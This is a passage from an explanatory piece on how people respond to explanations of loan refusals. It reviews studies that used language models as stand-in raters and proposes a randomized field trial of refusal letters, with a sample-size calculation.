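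The recourse task is closest to the loan applicant's position. In the original experiment, Japanese participants imagined they had failed to get a loan and rated how willing they would be to carry out various plans for getting one. They tended to be less willing when a plan required larger changes. Kenny and colleagues could not obtain the original materials, so they had the models rate 200 plans based on German credit data. The 0.51 means the models also tended to give lower ratings to plans that required larger changes. It does not measure how closely a model's rating of a plan matches a person's rating of the same plan.

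A lender might reasonably use such a test to discard plans that are obviously too demanding. The lender would learn little about a particular applicant, because the people Choudhury and colleagues interviewed had personal limits that no general measure of distance would reveal. Running one model a hundred times measures the variation in that model's answers, which can't be used as a measure of how much people differ. The model's answers also don't come from the experience of being refused a loan to repair a roof, though the same is true of answers from people who only imagined a refusal.

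Kenny and colleagues define the value of advice as the average of

(whether the person follows it) × (how much she benefits if she does)

but their test covers only stated willingness to follow it. They recommend using models to complement experiments with people, not to replace them.

Arunkumar V also used models as readers and is similarly cautious about the results. When an explanation named just one of several reasons, the six models chose changes that addressed every reason in only 1% to 4% of trials. When it named them all, the models did so in 11% to 96% of trials. This suggests that the missing information matters, but a worried applicant might read either version quite differently from a model.

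### The missing study

None of these studies followed people from a real refusal until they got what they had asked for, won an objection or gave up. Schinkel and colleagues followed real job applicants, but measured their well-being rather than what they did next.

A better study would take people whom a lender or agency had actually refused and randomly send each person one of several letters, all containing the reasons the law requires. One letter might give only those reasons, another might add the facts on file and the values needed for approval, and a third might give the same information in warmer words. Researchers would independently check the files to see which refusals rested on errors. They would test what people understood after a day and again after a week, and ask how they felt. Over the next year or two, they would record who corrected an error, who objected and won, who reapplied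 successfully, and who repaid the loan.

The study would have to be large, because most refusals probably do not rest on a false entry. Suppose 5% do, and a better letter raises the share of those people who find the error from 20% to 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance, each letter would need about

7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 290

people with a false entry, or 5,800 refused applicants in all. A large lender or benefits agency could supply that many, but it would have to let outsiders find out how often its refusals are mistaken.
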